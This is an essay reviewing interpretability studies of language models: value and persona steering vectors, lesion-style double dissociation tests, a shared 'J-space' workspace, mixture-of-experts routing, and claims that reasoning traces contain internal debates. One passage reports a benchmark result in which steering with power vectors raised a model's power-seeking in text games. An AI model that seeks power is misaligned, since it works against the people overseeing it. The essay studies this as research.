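The researchers took 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots and had a model answer them both with an empty system prompt and with one that told it to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. Human annotators agreed with 91.5% of its labels in a sample of 300. Within each condition, they subtracted the average activations of the answers that did not express the value from the average of those that did. This gave two vectors for each value, an unprompted one, which they call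 intrinsic, and a prompted one. Because both sides of each subtraction come from the same condition, the effect of having a prompt at all should largely cancel out.

It is less clear that the subject matter cancels out. In one example, the answer that expresses achievement is about raising a salary, while the answer that doesn't is about no longer measuring one's worth by productivity. The vectors may therefore partly encode what the user asked about.

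The two vectors for the same value overlapped, with a positive cosine similarity. Han and colleagues separated the overlap from the rest in two ways. For steering, they subtracted from each vector its component along the other, as in the example with (5, 0) and (4, 3). To classify neurons, they found the line along which the two vectors are jointly strongest and called it the shared axis. The perpendicular line in the plane of the two vectors represents the contrast between them, running from the unprompted-only direction to the prompted-only direction.

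If two vectors aren't exactly parallel, each has a component that the other lacks, even if both are noisy estimates of the same thing. A unique component is therefore only interesting if it has an effect of its own.

To measure the effects, the researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B as strongly as they could while keeping the drop in its general knowledge test score below five points. The model then completed a values questionnaire on a six-point scale. It also answered the items in free text, and GPT-4o scored those answers from 0 to 10. The table gives the average change over the ten values.

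| Vector added | Questionnaire, English | Questionnaire, five languages | Free text, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Both full vectors clearly work, even in languages other than English, the language they were derived from. On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect after the subtraction and the unprompted vector only 27%. Han and colleagues conclude that prompted vectors contain additional information, which probably explains why they steer better. In free text, however, each vector kept about half its effect, so in this model the asymmetry depends on the answer format. In Llama 3.1 8B, the asymmetry does appear in free text, where the prompted remainder raised scores by an average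 of 0.35 and the unprompted remainder by 0.03. Subtraction also shortens a vector, so the same α steers less strongly, which may account for some of the lost effect.

The results were less consistent in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Steering it raised the English questionnaire scores by 0.65 to 0.80 but mostly lowered the scores in other languages.

Amplifying individual neurons also suggested a large overlap between the prompted and unprompted cases. In Qwen2.5-7B, amplifying the shared neurons raised questionnaire scores by an average of 1.44 across the five languages, compared with 0.86 for the prompted-only neurons and 0.39 for the unprompted-only ones. The shared axes, unlike the contrast axes, also fell roughly into the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, with related values such as benevolence and universalism near each other.

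Some effects carried over from stated values to choices. In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, steering with the power vectors increased power-seeking by 6.6% unprompted and 11.3% prompted, while steering with the benevolence vectors reduced it by about 3%.

Claim 3 does not establish claim 4, because the direction that best identifies a value in the activations is not necessarily the best one for steering the model to express it. Classifiers trained on the activations could identify which answers expressed a value almost perfectly (an F1 score of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect). But steering Qwen2.5-7B along the direction such a classifier used raised unprompted value scores by 1.72, while steering along the difference in means raised them by 2.41.

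The mechanisms behind prompted and unprompted values therefore overlap but are not identical. If this holds for personas, an instruction to be cautious mostly draws on the model's existing representation of safety and adds something of its own. What prompting adds is surprisingly similar from one value to another. For each of ten values, Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted vector from the prompted one, and the differences had an average cosine of 0.476 with one another. They associate this common component with following instructions in general.

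So when a model is told to hold ten different values, some of the changes inside it are the same each time, as we would expect if a single performer were playing ten roles. But the study compares two ways of expressing the same value, so it doesn't show whether the insurer and the engineer have separate parts of the network.

### Many personas, few directions

The persona vectors mentioned earlier are also differences in means. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain description of a trait to extract its vector. Researchers later made vectors for both ends of each of the five standard personality dimensions and found that they could combine traits by adding their vectors.

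Han and colleagues compared their value vectors with persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness. The benevolence vector had a cosine with altruism of 0.31 unprompted and 0.42 prompted, while the power vector had 0.03 and 0.23. A power vector pointing even slightly towards altruism is odd. Persona vectors, like the prompted value vectors, come from prompted responses, so the 0.23 may partly reflect what all prompted responses have in common. Two reviewers' directions could look similar for the same reason.

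If traits add up, a model could play an insurer by combining high caution, moderate formality and low optimism. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers computed between 377 and 463 role vectors per model, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variance. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) interprets this as a space in which roles differ by their positions along a handful of directions. The main direction corresponds to how far the model has moved from its default assistant.

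This counts against a separate mechanism for every persona, though not decisively. The remaining 30% of the variance could contain whatever is distinctive about an insurer's judgement. Straight axes may also be a poor description of the space. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which covers about 2,000 personas, treats the space as curved and steers along the curve. If the space is curved, a straight line from the engineer to the insurer may pass through activations that correspond to no persona. Steering along that line could fail even though the network represents both personas.

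*The Assistant Axis* also reports nearly identical axes in the pre-trained and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, which suggests that the model learned them in pre-training. But the pre-trained version processed responses that the post-trained version had written, so some of the similarity may come from the text.

### Removing one viewpoint and sparing the other

Comparing directions can't show whether two parts can work without each other. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) likewise says that studies matching language models to brains show similar representations, but not whether stages of processing are separable. To test for separability, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation. For example, some people with brain injuries can speak but not sing, while others with different injuries can sing but not speak (*Vocabulary and the Brain*,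 2016). This suggests that speech and song depend on different parts of the brain.

The tester removes the insurer's part of the network and scores both reviewers. The tester then restores that part, removes the engineer's, and scores both reviewers again. The score could be the percentage of new plans on which a reviewer ranks a fixed list of concerns in the order its viewpoint predicts, so that its wording doesn't affect the score. The table shows two possible outcomes if both reviewers score 90 before any removal.

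| Part removed | Separate parts: insurer | Separate parts: engineer | General damage: insurer | General damage: engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's | 55 | 88 | 60 | 85 |
| Engineer's | 87 | 50 | 62 | 84 |

Removing only the insurer's part gives similar results whether the two parts are separate or the damage is general. The insurer loses 35 or 30 points and the engineer only 2 or 5, which looks like separation either way. The results differ when the tester removes the engineer's part. If the parts are separate, the engineer loses 40 points and the insurer 3. If the damage is general, the insurer again loses far more, 28 points to the engineer's 6, because any damage to the network affects the insurer most. Its task may be harder.

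To check this, the tester can remove a random direction of the same size. If the insurer's score again drops to about 60, the original removal was not specific to the insurer. The tester should also measure ordinary abilities, as Han and colleagues did when they limited the loss on the knowledge test. Damage may not show in a reviewer's score if that score starts close to the maximum, so the two scores should start at similar levels, well below the maximum.

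When two directions overlap, removing one also removes part of the other. At a cosine of 0.8, removing the insurer's direction removes 0.8² = 64% of the squared length of the engineer's, so the engineer may fail even if it has a part of its own. The tester can instead remove only the part of each direction that the other doesn't share, such as (0, 3) in the earlier example, and check whether each removal impairs only the matching viewpoint.

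Even a network with only one relevant setting can produce a double dissociation. Suppose the two reviewers differ only in caution, and the tester defines the insurer's direction as the insurer's activations minus the engineer's, and the engineer's direction as the reverse. Steering against the insurer's direction lowers caution and spoils the insurer's judgements, while steering against the engineer's direction raises caution and spoils the engineer's. Ablating the directions instead would reveal the single setting, because both lie on the same line and removing either one must give the same scores. Subtracting the plain model's activations from each reviewer's helps, but the problem returns if the reviewers differ from the plain model only in caution, with the insurer more cautious and the engineer less. A cosine near −1 between their directions would suggest this problem.

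Researchers have tried similar tests on basic language abilities, using aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, as a guide. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) explains that, in people, Broca's aphasia typically makes speech effortful and ungrammatical but leaves comprehension fairly intact, while Wernicke's aphasia leaves speech fluent but disrupts its meaning.

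*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damaging a model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, caused different symptoms than damaging its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Feed-forward damage led to vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) isolated circuits for functions such as grammatical fluency, but found that the patterns of impairment were highly entangled.

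Two reviewers have far more in common than grammar and meaning do, including the same facts about pumps and the same general ability to reason. A tester should therefore expect a partial dissociation at most, and its size is more informative than a pass or fail. If removing a part has no effect, that is weak evidence against separate parts, since another part of the network may do the same job.

Han and colleagues' steering and amplification experiments show what adding a vector can do, but not whether the model depends on that vector, so they do not amount to a double dissociation.

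### A workspace that every viewpoint may share

Separate parts might still have to exchange information. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain contains many specialised processors working in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace they can all read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses what this means for consciousness, but whether the model is conscious doesn't affect whether its viewpoints are separate.

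For each token in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues estimated which small change in the activations would make the model more likely to produce that token next or later in the text. They averaged these estimates over a thousand prompts to get one direction per token. Typically only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The researchers call combinations of a few of these directions the J-space.

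Researchers tested whether a model's internal concepts affect its answers by swapping one for another. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the internal direction for "spider" becomes active even though the word never appears. Swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

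In another test, researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that each asked for a different fact about it. If many parts of the network read the same representation, the swap should change all the answers to match. It did so in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the J-space, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Suppressing the most active J-space directions reduced accuracy to near zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions.

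A common workspace is not by itself evidence against separate viewpoints. Five people can share a whiteboard and keep their own opinions, and global workspace theory assumes separate processors. But Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of clearly separate modules, so their result does not support separate viewpoints either.

The workspace gives a reason to expect shared errors. If it wrongly represents the two pumps as independent, the insurer and the engineer may both reason from that mistake. A tester could replace "independent" with "dependent" there while each of the five reviewers assesses the plan. If all five verdicts change in the same way, the reviewers probably share a premise. If the engineer then objects to the wiring and the insurer to the liability, they may still be judging that premise differently.

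The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because an insurer's caution might operate automatically, as the choice of language did in the Spanish passage, and so might not depend on the J-space. The method also works mainly for concepts that a single token can name, which excludes many that matter in a safety review.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that when a post-trained model plays a character other than Claude, the J-space sometimes marks the responses as fictional. If "fictional" became active during the insurer's review, that would suggest the network represents the review as a performance. This would fit Marks and colleagues' finding that the assistant's preferences can show through when the model writes someone else's words, but it wouldn't show that the insurer and the engineer reach their judgements in the same way.

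The study also gives a reason to be careful with cosine similarity. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping in another concept's J-space part put that concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. If two directions matched on the remaining 93% but were orthogonal inside the J-space, their cosine similarity would be about 0.93, and a tester might wrongly conclude that they had the same effect.

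### Why "experts" need not be viewpoints

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative blocks of neurons called experts, a name that may suggest separate viewpoints. In the token-choice design that *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, a small router at each of these layers scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. A single sentence from the insurer's review may therefore pass through many experts, and the engineer's review may use most of the same ones.

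The experts often specialise in quite mundane things. In *OpenMoE* (2024), the router sent a given token to the same expert whatever the context. One expert received both "has" and "had", and another received "will" and "would". With such a router, the word "pump" would take the same route in all five reviews. *RouterInterp* (2026) applied an earlier analysis of the Mixtral model to a newer model and found that most experts received text from each domain at close to its overall rate or below. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), experts in the later layers performed narrow grammatical or functional operations rather than covering broad subjects.

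Context affects which neurons a model selects, but these differences don't follow the boundaries between experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) measured how much the neurons selected in one domain overlapped with those selected in another. In the OLMoE model, the overlap was 23.68% across all tokens and 48.24% among tokens that occurred in every group of texts. Common words therefore explain some of the overlap between domains. But the model still selected partly different neurons for the same words in different domains, and those neurons sat inside experts that served several domains. If the insurer has neurons of its own, they may also be scattered across experts that every reviewer uses.

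Experts can match subjects more closely when whole texts are routed together. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites evidence that experts learn shallow features of syntax when the router chooses for each token, and more about subject matter when it makes one choice for a whole sequence. *DEMix Layers* (2021) uses labels to send each training document to the expert for its domain. A developer could use the same design to train one block on insurers' writing and another on engineers'. The two reviewers would then have separate blocks but would still share the rest of the network. To find out whether their judgements depend on those blocks, the tester would still have to remove the insurer's block and see whether the engineer's reviews change.

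## The claim that reasoning models hold an internal debate

The manager may not need to prompt five reviewers. According to the society-of-thought reading, a single reasoning model given the safety plan already debates it in its reasoning trace, with one voice ready to approve and another asking what powers the backup pump. Kim and colleagues make the most detailed case for this reading in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They attribute much of these models' advantage to simulated exchanges between perspectives, and not just to longer traces.

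The newsletter Import AI (2026) took the study further, counting it among findings that suggest language models "are becoming alive", in the sense that they must simulate other perspectives and minds to solve hard problems. Kim and colleagues are more careful, and decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one computational mind simulating a discussion. That is close to the distinction between internal and performed diversity, so the study leaves open the question that matters most here.

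### Counting the voices

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They gave the same problems to instruction-tuned models, including one from the same family as each reasoning model (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct). Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in every trace: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. The researchers compared models on the same problems and adjusted for trace length, since longer traces have more room for these behaviours.

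The share of traces with more than one question-and-answer exchange was 34.5 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 45.9 points higher for QwQ-32B than for its counterpart. Shifts of perspective were also more common, by 21.3 and 37.8 points respectively. Conflict, the behaviour most like a debate, was 29.3 points more common in QwQ-32B, but the main text lists no significant increase for DeepSeek-R1.

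These results support a version of claim 1, because the text within a trace is more varied. They are weaker evidence of a debate, because the judge's instructions give "Wait, that can't be right" as an example of a conflict between perspectives. A single reasoner who notices a dropped minus sign would write the same thing, so the definition counts ordinary self-correction as a second perspective.

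The judge next estimated how many voices each trace contained, described their expertise and filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each one. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven voices, and it found one in DeepSeek-V3's attempt. The voices in the reasoning models' traces differed more from one another in agreeableness and neuroticism, but less in conscientiousness, than those in the other models' traces.

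Some of this variety in personality may just reflect different steps of reasoning. One of the seven voices objected that a draft added an idea missing from the original, and the judge rated it low in agreeableness and high in neuroticism. But checking a draft involves raising such objections, so any trace that contains both proposals and checks would probably appear to have voices with different personalities, even if one process wrote all of it.

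It is also unclear how much these behaviours contribute to accuracy. The full paper attributes more than 20% of the reasoning models' advantage to them, while Kim and colleagues' abstract on Google's research site puts the share at over 60%. Both figures come from analysing how the behaviours and accuracy vary together, so neither shows how accuracy would change if only the behaviours changed.

### A judge tested on real speakers

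Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with two to eight participants. They removed the speakers' names and merged each debate into one block of text. The judge's estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. The judge attributed 82% of the tokens to the right person in debates with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four.

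The 82% should be compared with 50%, the lowest possible score for a judge that uses two labels for two speakers, and it is well above that. The judge can only label the speakers "perspective 1" and "perspective 2", so the researchers matched labels to people in whichever way gave the higher score. If one matching gets 40% of the tokens right, the opposite matching gets 60%, and the judge's score is 60%.

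A more serious limitation is that every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show how often the judge finds several voices in one author's work. The judge does sometimes find only one voice, as in DeepSeek-V3's rewriting, but nobody knows how it would handle a mathematician's working notes or a philosopher's invented dialogue. If it found three voices in a dialogue by Plato, they would be three characters written by one author. Single-author texts like these would make a good control, because a reasoning trace also comes from one network. The validation also doesn't compare the personality scores with the debaters' real personalities.

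The judge assesses each trace separately, so the results provide little evidence about claim 2. It may find a sceptical verifier in a chemistry problem and another in an algebra problem, but this doesn't show that the two apply the same standards. The study also doesn't measure whether the voices make different mistakes, as claim 5 requires.

### Steering towards "Oh!"

For causal evidence, Kim and colleagues used a smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They examined it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once. People then try to interpret these features. From the 32,768 features at one layer, Kim and colleagues chose feature 30939, which activates on words such as "Oh!" in conversation. They steered the model with this feature while it played Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to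 reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Steering raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%. All four conversational behaviours became more frequent, and the model checked its result against the target about 5.8 more times per trace. Steering in the opposite direction made these behaviours rarer and lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

This is good evidence that the feature affects both how the model writes and how well it performs. It is weaker evidence for claim 4, because a marker of surprise is not a viewpoint. If Evans and colleagues are right, suppressing internal disagreement should lower accuracy. It did, but only by 3.3 points, whereas encouraging disagreement raised accuracy by 27.7 points. The behaviours that steering suppressed therefore seem to have contributed little to the unsteered model's accuracy, although the suppression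 may have been incomplete.

To test whether any conversational feature would help, Kim and colleagues also steered with 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, using 16 puzzles for each. The conversational features did better by 4.17 points on average, so most of the benefit of feature 30939 must come from something more specific than being conversational. Even the 4.17-point difference may have another cause. The researchers chose conversational features that tend to activate near the start of a sentence but didn't require this of the others, and features active there may be more likely to make the model begin a new step.

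Checking and trying again could also produce the gain without separate perspectives. Kim and colleagues estimate that about 22% of the effect on accuracy came through the four cognitive behaviours they counted, including checking and backtracking, and that the rest was direct. But the "direct" share includes the effect of any intermediate step they left out, such as the number of combinations the model tried.

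The number of attempts matters a great deal in Countdown. For example, if each attempt had a 15% chance of reaching the target and the model always recognised a success, it would solve 1 − 0.85² = 28% of puzzles in two attempts and 1 − 0.85⁵ = 56% in five. A single reasoner who made three extra attempts would then match the whole gain from steering. The study doesn't rule out this explanation, because its comparison of accuracy between features adjusts for the puzzle but not for the length of the trace.

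d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, improved accuracy with a much plainer intervention. They let a model answer, then asked again with an added sentence saying that it needed to reconsider and think step by step. When the model had been uncertain, this raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 8.41 points. The added sentence mentions no second person and no other point of view. Some of the gain may come simply from having a second attempt, but that would also be an explanation without perspectives.

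### Personality features and words about attitudes

Kim and colleagues then looked for diversity in the activations. They had a language model sort the 32,768 features using short descriptions of what activates them. It labelled 5,455 as related to personality and 15,436 as related to expertise, together 64% of the total. Steering with feature 30939 increased the number of different features active in a trace by about 316 for personality and about 391 for expertise, after adjustment for length.

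The expertise category includes programming terms and financial concepts, so it is closer to a list of subjects than of experts. The personality features are more interesting because they increased by 5.8% of their category, compared with 2.5% for expertise. But the examples in the paper include "informal expressions of confusion or frustration" and references to emotional themes in stories. A model that generates "Oh!" and complaints about its lack of progress should activate features like these, whether or not the complaints come from a separate reasoner.

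Another of their checks shows the problem more clearly. They gave traces from DeepSeek-R1 and other models to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded which of Llama's features became active. DeepSeek-R1's traces activated the most diverse set. But these activations come from a different network reading the finished text, so they can't show how DeepSeek-R1 produced it. The result again confirms claim 1, that the text is varied, but doesn't test claim 3 for DeepSeek-R1.

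A feature's description can also be misleading. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few words or short phrases associated with each feature into text without reasoning was enough to increase the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. They tested 248 of the remaining features by having another model write counterexamples, such as ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

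The definition is strict, and Ma and colleagues point out that reasoning may be spread across many features. They tested the same distilled model as Kim and colleagues, but at a different layer and with a different autoencoder, and they didn't test feature 30939. Their method would still work well on the personality features. A tester could insert a few frustrated remarks into a recipe. If the "frustration" feature responds as strongly as it does in a reasoning trace, it detects a tone of writing.

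### Whether written voices match the activations

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how closely a model's text corresponds to its activations. They defined eight reasoning personas, such as planner, explorer, solver and verifier, and found an activation direction for each by comparing responses to prompts that encouraged and discouraged the role. They then measured how strongly each direction was active at every step of a reasoning trace in four models.

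If a trace switches between distinct internal reasoners, the verifier's direction should be more active than the others in passages that verify something. Herrmann and colleagues had a language model label each paragraph with a persona, then ranked the eight directions by their activity in that paragraph. The score is 1 if the labelled persona always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The baseline ranked the personas by how common they were, using the same order for every paragraph. The activations beat this baseline in only two models, with scores of 0.51 against 0.50 and 0.54 against 0.49. In the one model that wasn't a reasoning model, the activations scored 0.35 and the baseline scored 0.59.

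The mismatch may be partly due to the labels, since one paragraph can explore and verify at once. But the eight directions also overlapped heavily, with an effective rank between 1.85 and 3.74, depending on the model. The solver's and verifier's directions had an average absolute cosine of about 0.75. Some of this overlap could come from the similar prompts used to find the directions. Still, on this evidence, the solver and verifier are among the hardest roles to distinguish, although they are the two that most need to be separate in a debate.

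The directions helped predict whether an answer was correct, but random directions did about as well. Steering towards the personas that predicted success at particular points in the trace improved accuracy by 0.8 to 4.4 points in three models. In the fourth, Phi-4-reasoning, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 38.5%. Each model answered only 504 questions, and Herrmann and colleagues report no significance tests, so the small gains may be due to chance. They use "polylogue" only as a name for the changing pattern of activity, and say it doesn't imply discrete agents or voices.

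This supports claim 3 only weakly, and claim 4 even less. It doesn't refute either claim, because the researchers chose the eight roles from a theory of human problem-solving, and a network might divide the work differently.

### Training on dialogue and monologue

Kim and colleagues' training experiments avoid some of these difficulties because they change what a model learns and then measure the result. In the first, they trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown, with a reward based 90% on accuracy and 10% on format. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questioning increased even though it wasn't rewarded, which is the result Evans and colleagues rely on, and conflict increased too. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly changed.

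By step 120, the judge identified two personas that called themselves "we". Kim and colleagues interpret this as the personas recognizing that they are a group. But mathematicians often write "we" even when working alone, and Ma and colleagues found that some of the supposed reasoning features they studied responded to this kind of formal phrasing, including "We are given".

The second experiment compared two ways of preparing a model for the same reward-based training. Kim and colleagues had a larger model solve 600 puzzles correctly, once as a conversation between two, three or four personas and once as a monologue. They used 500 solutions in each format to prepare a small model and kept the rest for validation. The table gives approximate accuracy during the reward-based training.

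| Model and training step | Prepared with dialogue | Prepared with monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

Both models learned faster at first with dialogue. In Llama the gap had grown to 22 points by step 150, whereas in Qwen the advantage was mainly early. Kim and colleagues write that dialogue leads to higher final accuracy, but in their caption for the same curves they write that both formats eventually converge. The evidence is therefore better for faster learning than for a lasting advantage.

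The puzzles and answers were the same, so the format must have made the difference, but the two formats differed in more than the number of voices. In the example that Kim and colleagues print, the dialogue's first attempt gives 20, a speaker notes that the target is 32, and the recalculation starts. The monologue goes straight to the solution and checks it once. If the other examples are similar, the dialogues taught the model how to recover from a failed attempt, and the monologues mostly didn't. Monologues with the same failures and corrections might have worked just as well.

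Kim and colleagues also found that training a model on Countdown dialogues first helped it learn a very different task, judging whether political claims were true. This suggests the model had learned something more general than arithmetic. However, they compared it with a model that had no such training, so the benefit could have come from the practice in reasoning rather than the dialogue. The abstract on Google's site reports that even dialogues with wrong solutions speed up learning, but only compared with training on answers alone, without any reasoning.

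### Changes of mind that change little

If the voices in a trace corrected one another, changes of strategy should often turn a wrong answer into a right one. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro looked for such corrections in more than a million traces from small Qwen and Llama models, which they trained on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Only about 6.3% of traces contained a change of strategy, and these traces were usually less accurate than the others. Changes of strategy didn't become more common with training.

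This seems to conflict with the increase in perspective shifts that Kim and colleagues saw. But d'Aliberti and Ribeiro counted only cases in which the model abandoned its approach, whereas Kim and colleagues also counted a move to a different idea or assumption. The lower accuracy doesn't prove that changing strategy does harm, since a model may switch mainly when it is already stuck.

*First Try Matters* (2025) examined what models write after they reach a first candidate answer. Most of this reflection confirmed the answer, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. *AhaPro* (2026) gives an example of a model that reaches a better line of reasoning and then fails to keep it. The paper therefore recommends measuring separately whether a model finds an improvement and whether it adopts it.

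The timing of the doubts also matters. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, had Qwen3-8B write 100 traces for each of 60 problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The same model, with its reasoning turned off, then scored each line for how strongly it retracted or revisited earlier work. The researchers grouped backtracks that began within 500 words of one another into bursts.

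At a moderate threshold, almost every wrong trace and at least 93% of correct ones contained a backtrack. The first backtrack tended to come earlier in correct traces, at around 2,000 words on the 2024 problems, compared with around 3,000 in wrong ones. The traces differed most near the end, with backtracks making up 4–5% of lines in the last twentieth of correct traces and 21–25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also averaged about 4.7 bursts of two or more backtracks, compared with about 1.8 in correct ones.

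Hard problems may explain some of this difference, because they lead to more errors and more backtracking. But a judge that counts expressions of conflict could rate a late burst of them as an especially lively debate, when it is more often a sign that the model is failing. If the trace about the safety plan ends in a rapid series of second thoughts about the pumps, that is a reason for the manager to doubt the verdict. A supporter of the society-of-thought reading could reply that human groups also fail when they argue without reaching agreement. That is reasonable, but it means the amount of argument in a trace is poor evidence of useful diversity.

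The content of a reasoning trace can still affect the answer, and none of these studies shows that traces are useless. It is unclear whether the apparent speakers in a trace correspond to different ways of judging.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

A better training comparison would use four versions of the same solutions, written in one voice or several, with or without failed attempts and corrections. The steps, lengths and answers would otherwise match. If only checking helps, models trained on the two versions with corrections should do equally well. If multiple perspectives also help, the model trained on several voices with corrections should do better than the one trained on a single voice with the same corrections.

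Even if training on several voices worked better, that would show only that writing in voices is useful, and a single process could write that way too. The tester would therefore next look for separate parts behind the solver and the checker in the model that learned from several voices with corrections. The tester would find a direction for each role on arithmetic problems, after removing words such as "wait" and "oh" from the text, and confirm that the two directions still distinguish the roles on safety plans. The tester would then ablate each direction separately and measure how often the model's first attempt is right and how often it catches a planted mistake. Separate parts would be favoured by a double dissociation, in which ablating the solver direction harms only the first attempts and ablating the checker direction harms only the catching of mistakes.

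The last test is whether the checker's voice adds any knowledge that the solver's voice lacks. Countdown is unsuitable for this because checking a sum is much easier than finding it. Safety plans are better because recognising that two pumps share a circuit takes much the same knowledge in either role. The tester would collect plans on which the solver misses the flaw in 19 runs out of 20, and stop each trace after the wrong verdict. The tester would then continue each trace many times with the checker's voice taking over, and many times with the solver's voice continuing after an equally long instruction to check its work.

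If both continuations find the flaw about equally often, the second voice is another way of writing "check this again". If the checker finds it in half the runs and the single voice still finds it in about one in 20, the two judge differently, and removing the checker's direction should eliminate that advantage.

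## Checking the tests on models whose structure is known

Any of these tests could be wrong about the five reviewers without anyone noticing, because nobody knows what the network contains. Doctors learn how reliable a blood test is by trying it on people known to have the disease and people known not to have it. A test for internal diversity likewise needs known positives, which are models with separate parts for their viewpoints, and known negatives, which are models that produce the same viewpoints without separate parts. The negatives are needed because a test that gave a positive result for every model would look perfect if it were tried only on positives.

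### Two models with matching outputs

A developer could build the positive case, model A, from one base network and five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The developer would leave the base network unchanged and train each adapter on safety-plan reviews by a different kind of reviewer, such as insurers or engineers. A router would then switch on the adapter that matches the reviewer's title in the system prompt. For the negative case, model B, the developer would train a single network, without adapters or a router, to imitate A's reviews.

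The developer first checks that A and B give the same verdicts and objections on new plans. The tester then writes down what will count as a positive result and runs every test on both models without knowing which is which. The tester can't have the weight files, because they would reveal the adapters and unblind the study. An interface that returns activations and accepts interventions is enough.

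Model A is a positive case for claims 3 and 4, since switching off the insurer's adapter removes what the insurer learned and leaves the other four adapters intact. It isn't necessarily a positive case for claim 5, because all five adapters depend on the same base network and may share its blind spots. To calibrate the tests of shared error, the developer could train the same false belief into two adapters and a different false belief into each of the other three.

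If B is a good imitation, the behavioural tests should give the same results for both models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an exact case of this with two tiny networks. One has feedback among its four units and the other is a simple chain, but their outputs depend on their inputs in the same way at the moment of measurement. Trials that only set the input and read that output can't distinguish the networks, however many are run. Recording one interior unit as well distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

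He and colleagues generalise this with a quantity they call the information distance, D\*. With the best choice of experiments, D\* is the average evidence per trial that distinguishes the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If D\* is zero, more data cannot help. Otherwise, a tester who accepts an error rate of α needs at least ln(1/α)/D\* trials on average. With α at 5% and D\* at 0.1, that is about 30 trials.

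However, B's label is uncertain, because training B on A's outputs determines what B does but not how it does it. Kumar and colleagues point out that a large model could represent the same principle more than once when once would be enough, so B might develop a separate part for the insurer without anyone intending it. He and colleagues also found that training leaves room for such differences. They trained 30 small networks to 100% accuracy on one task. Ten networks needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four. If a test finds separate parts in B, the result may therefore be a false alarm, or B may really have them.

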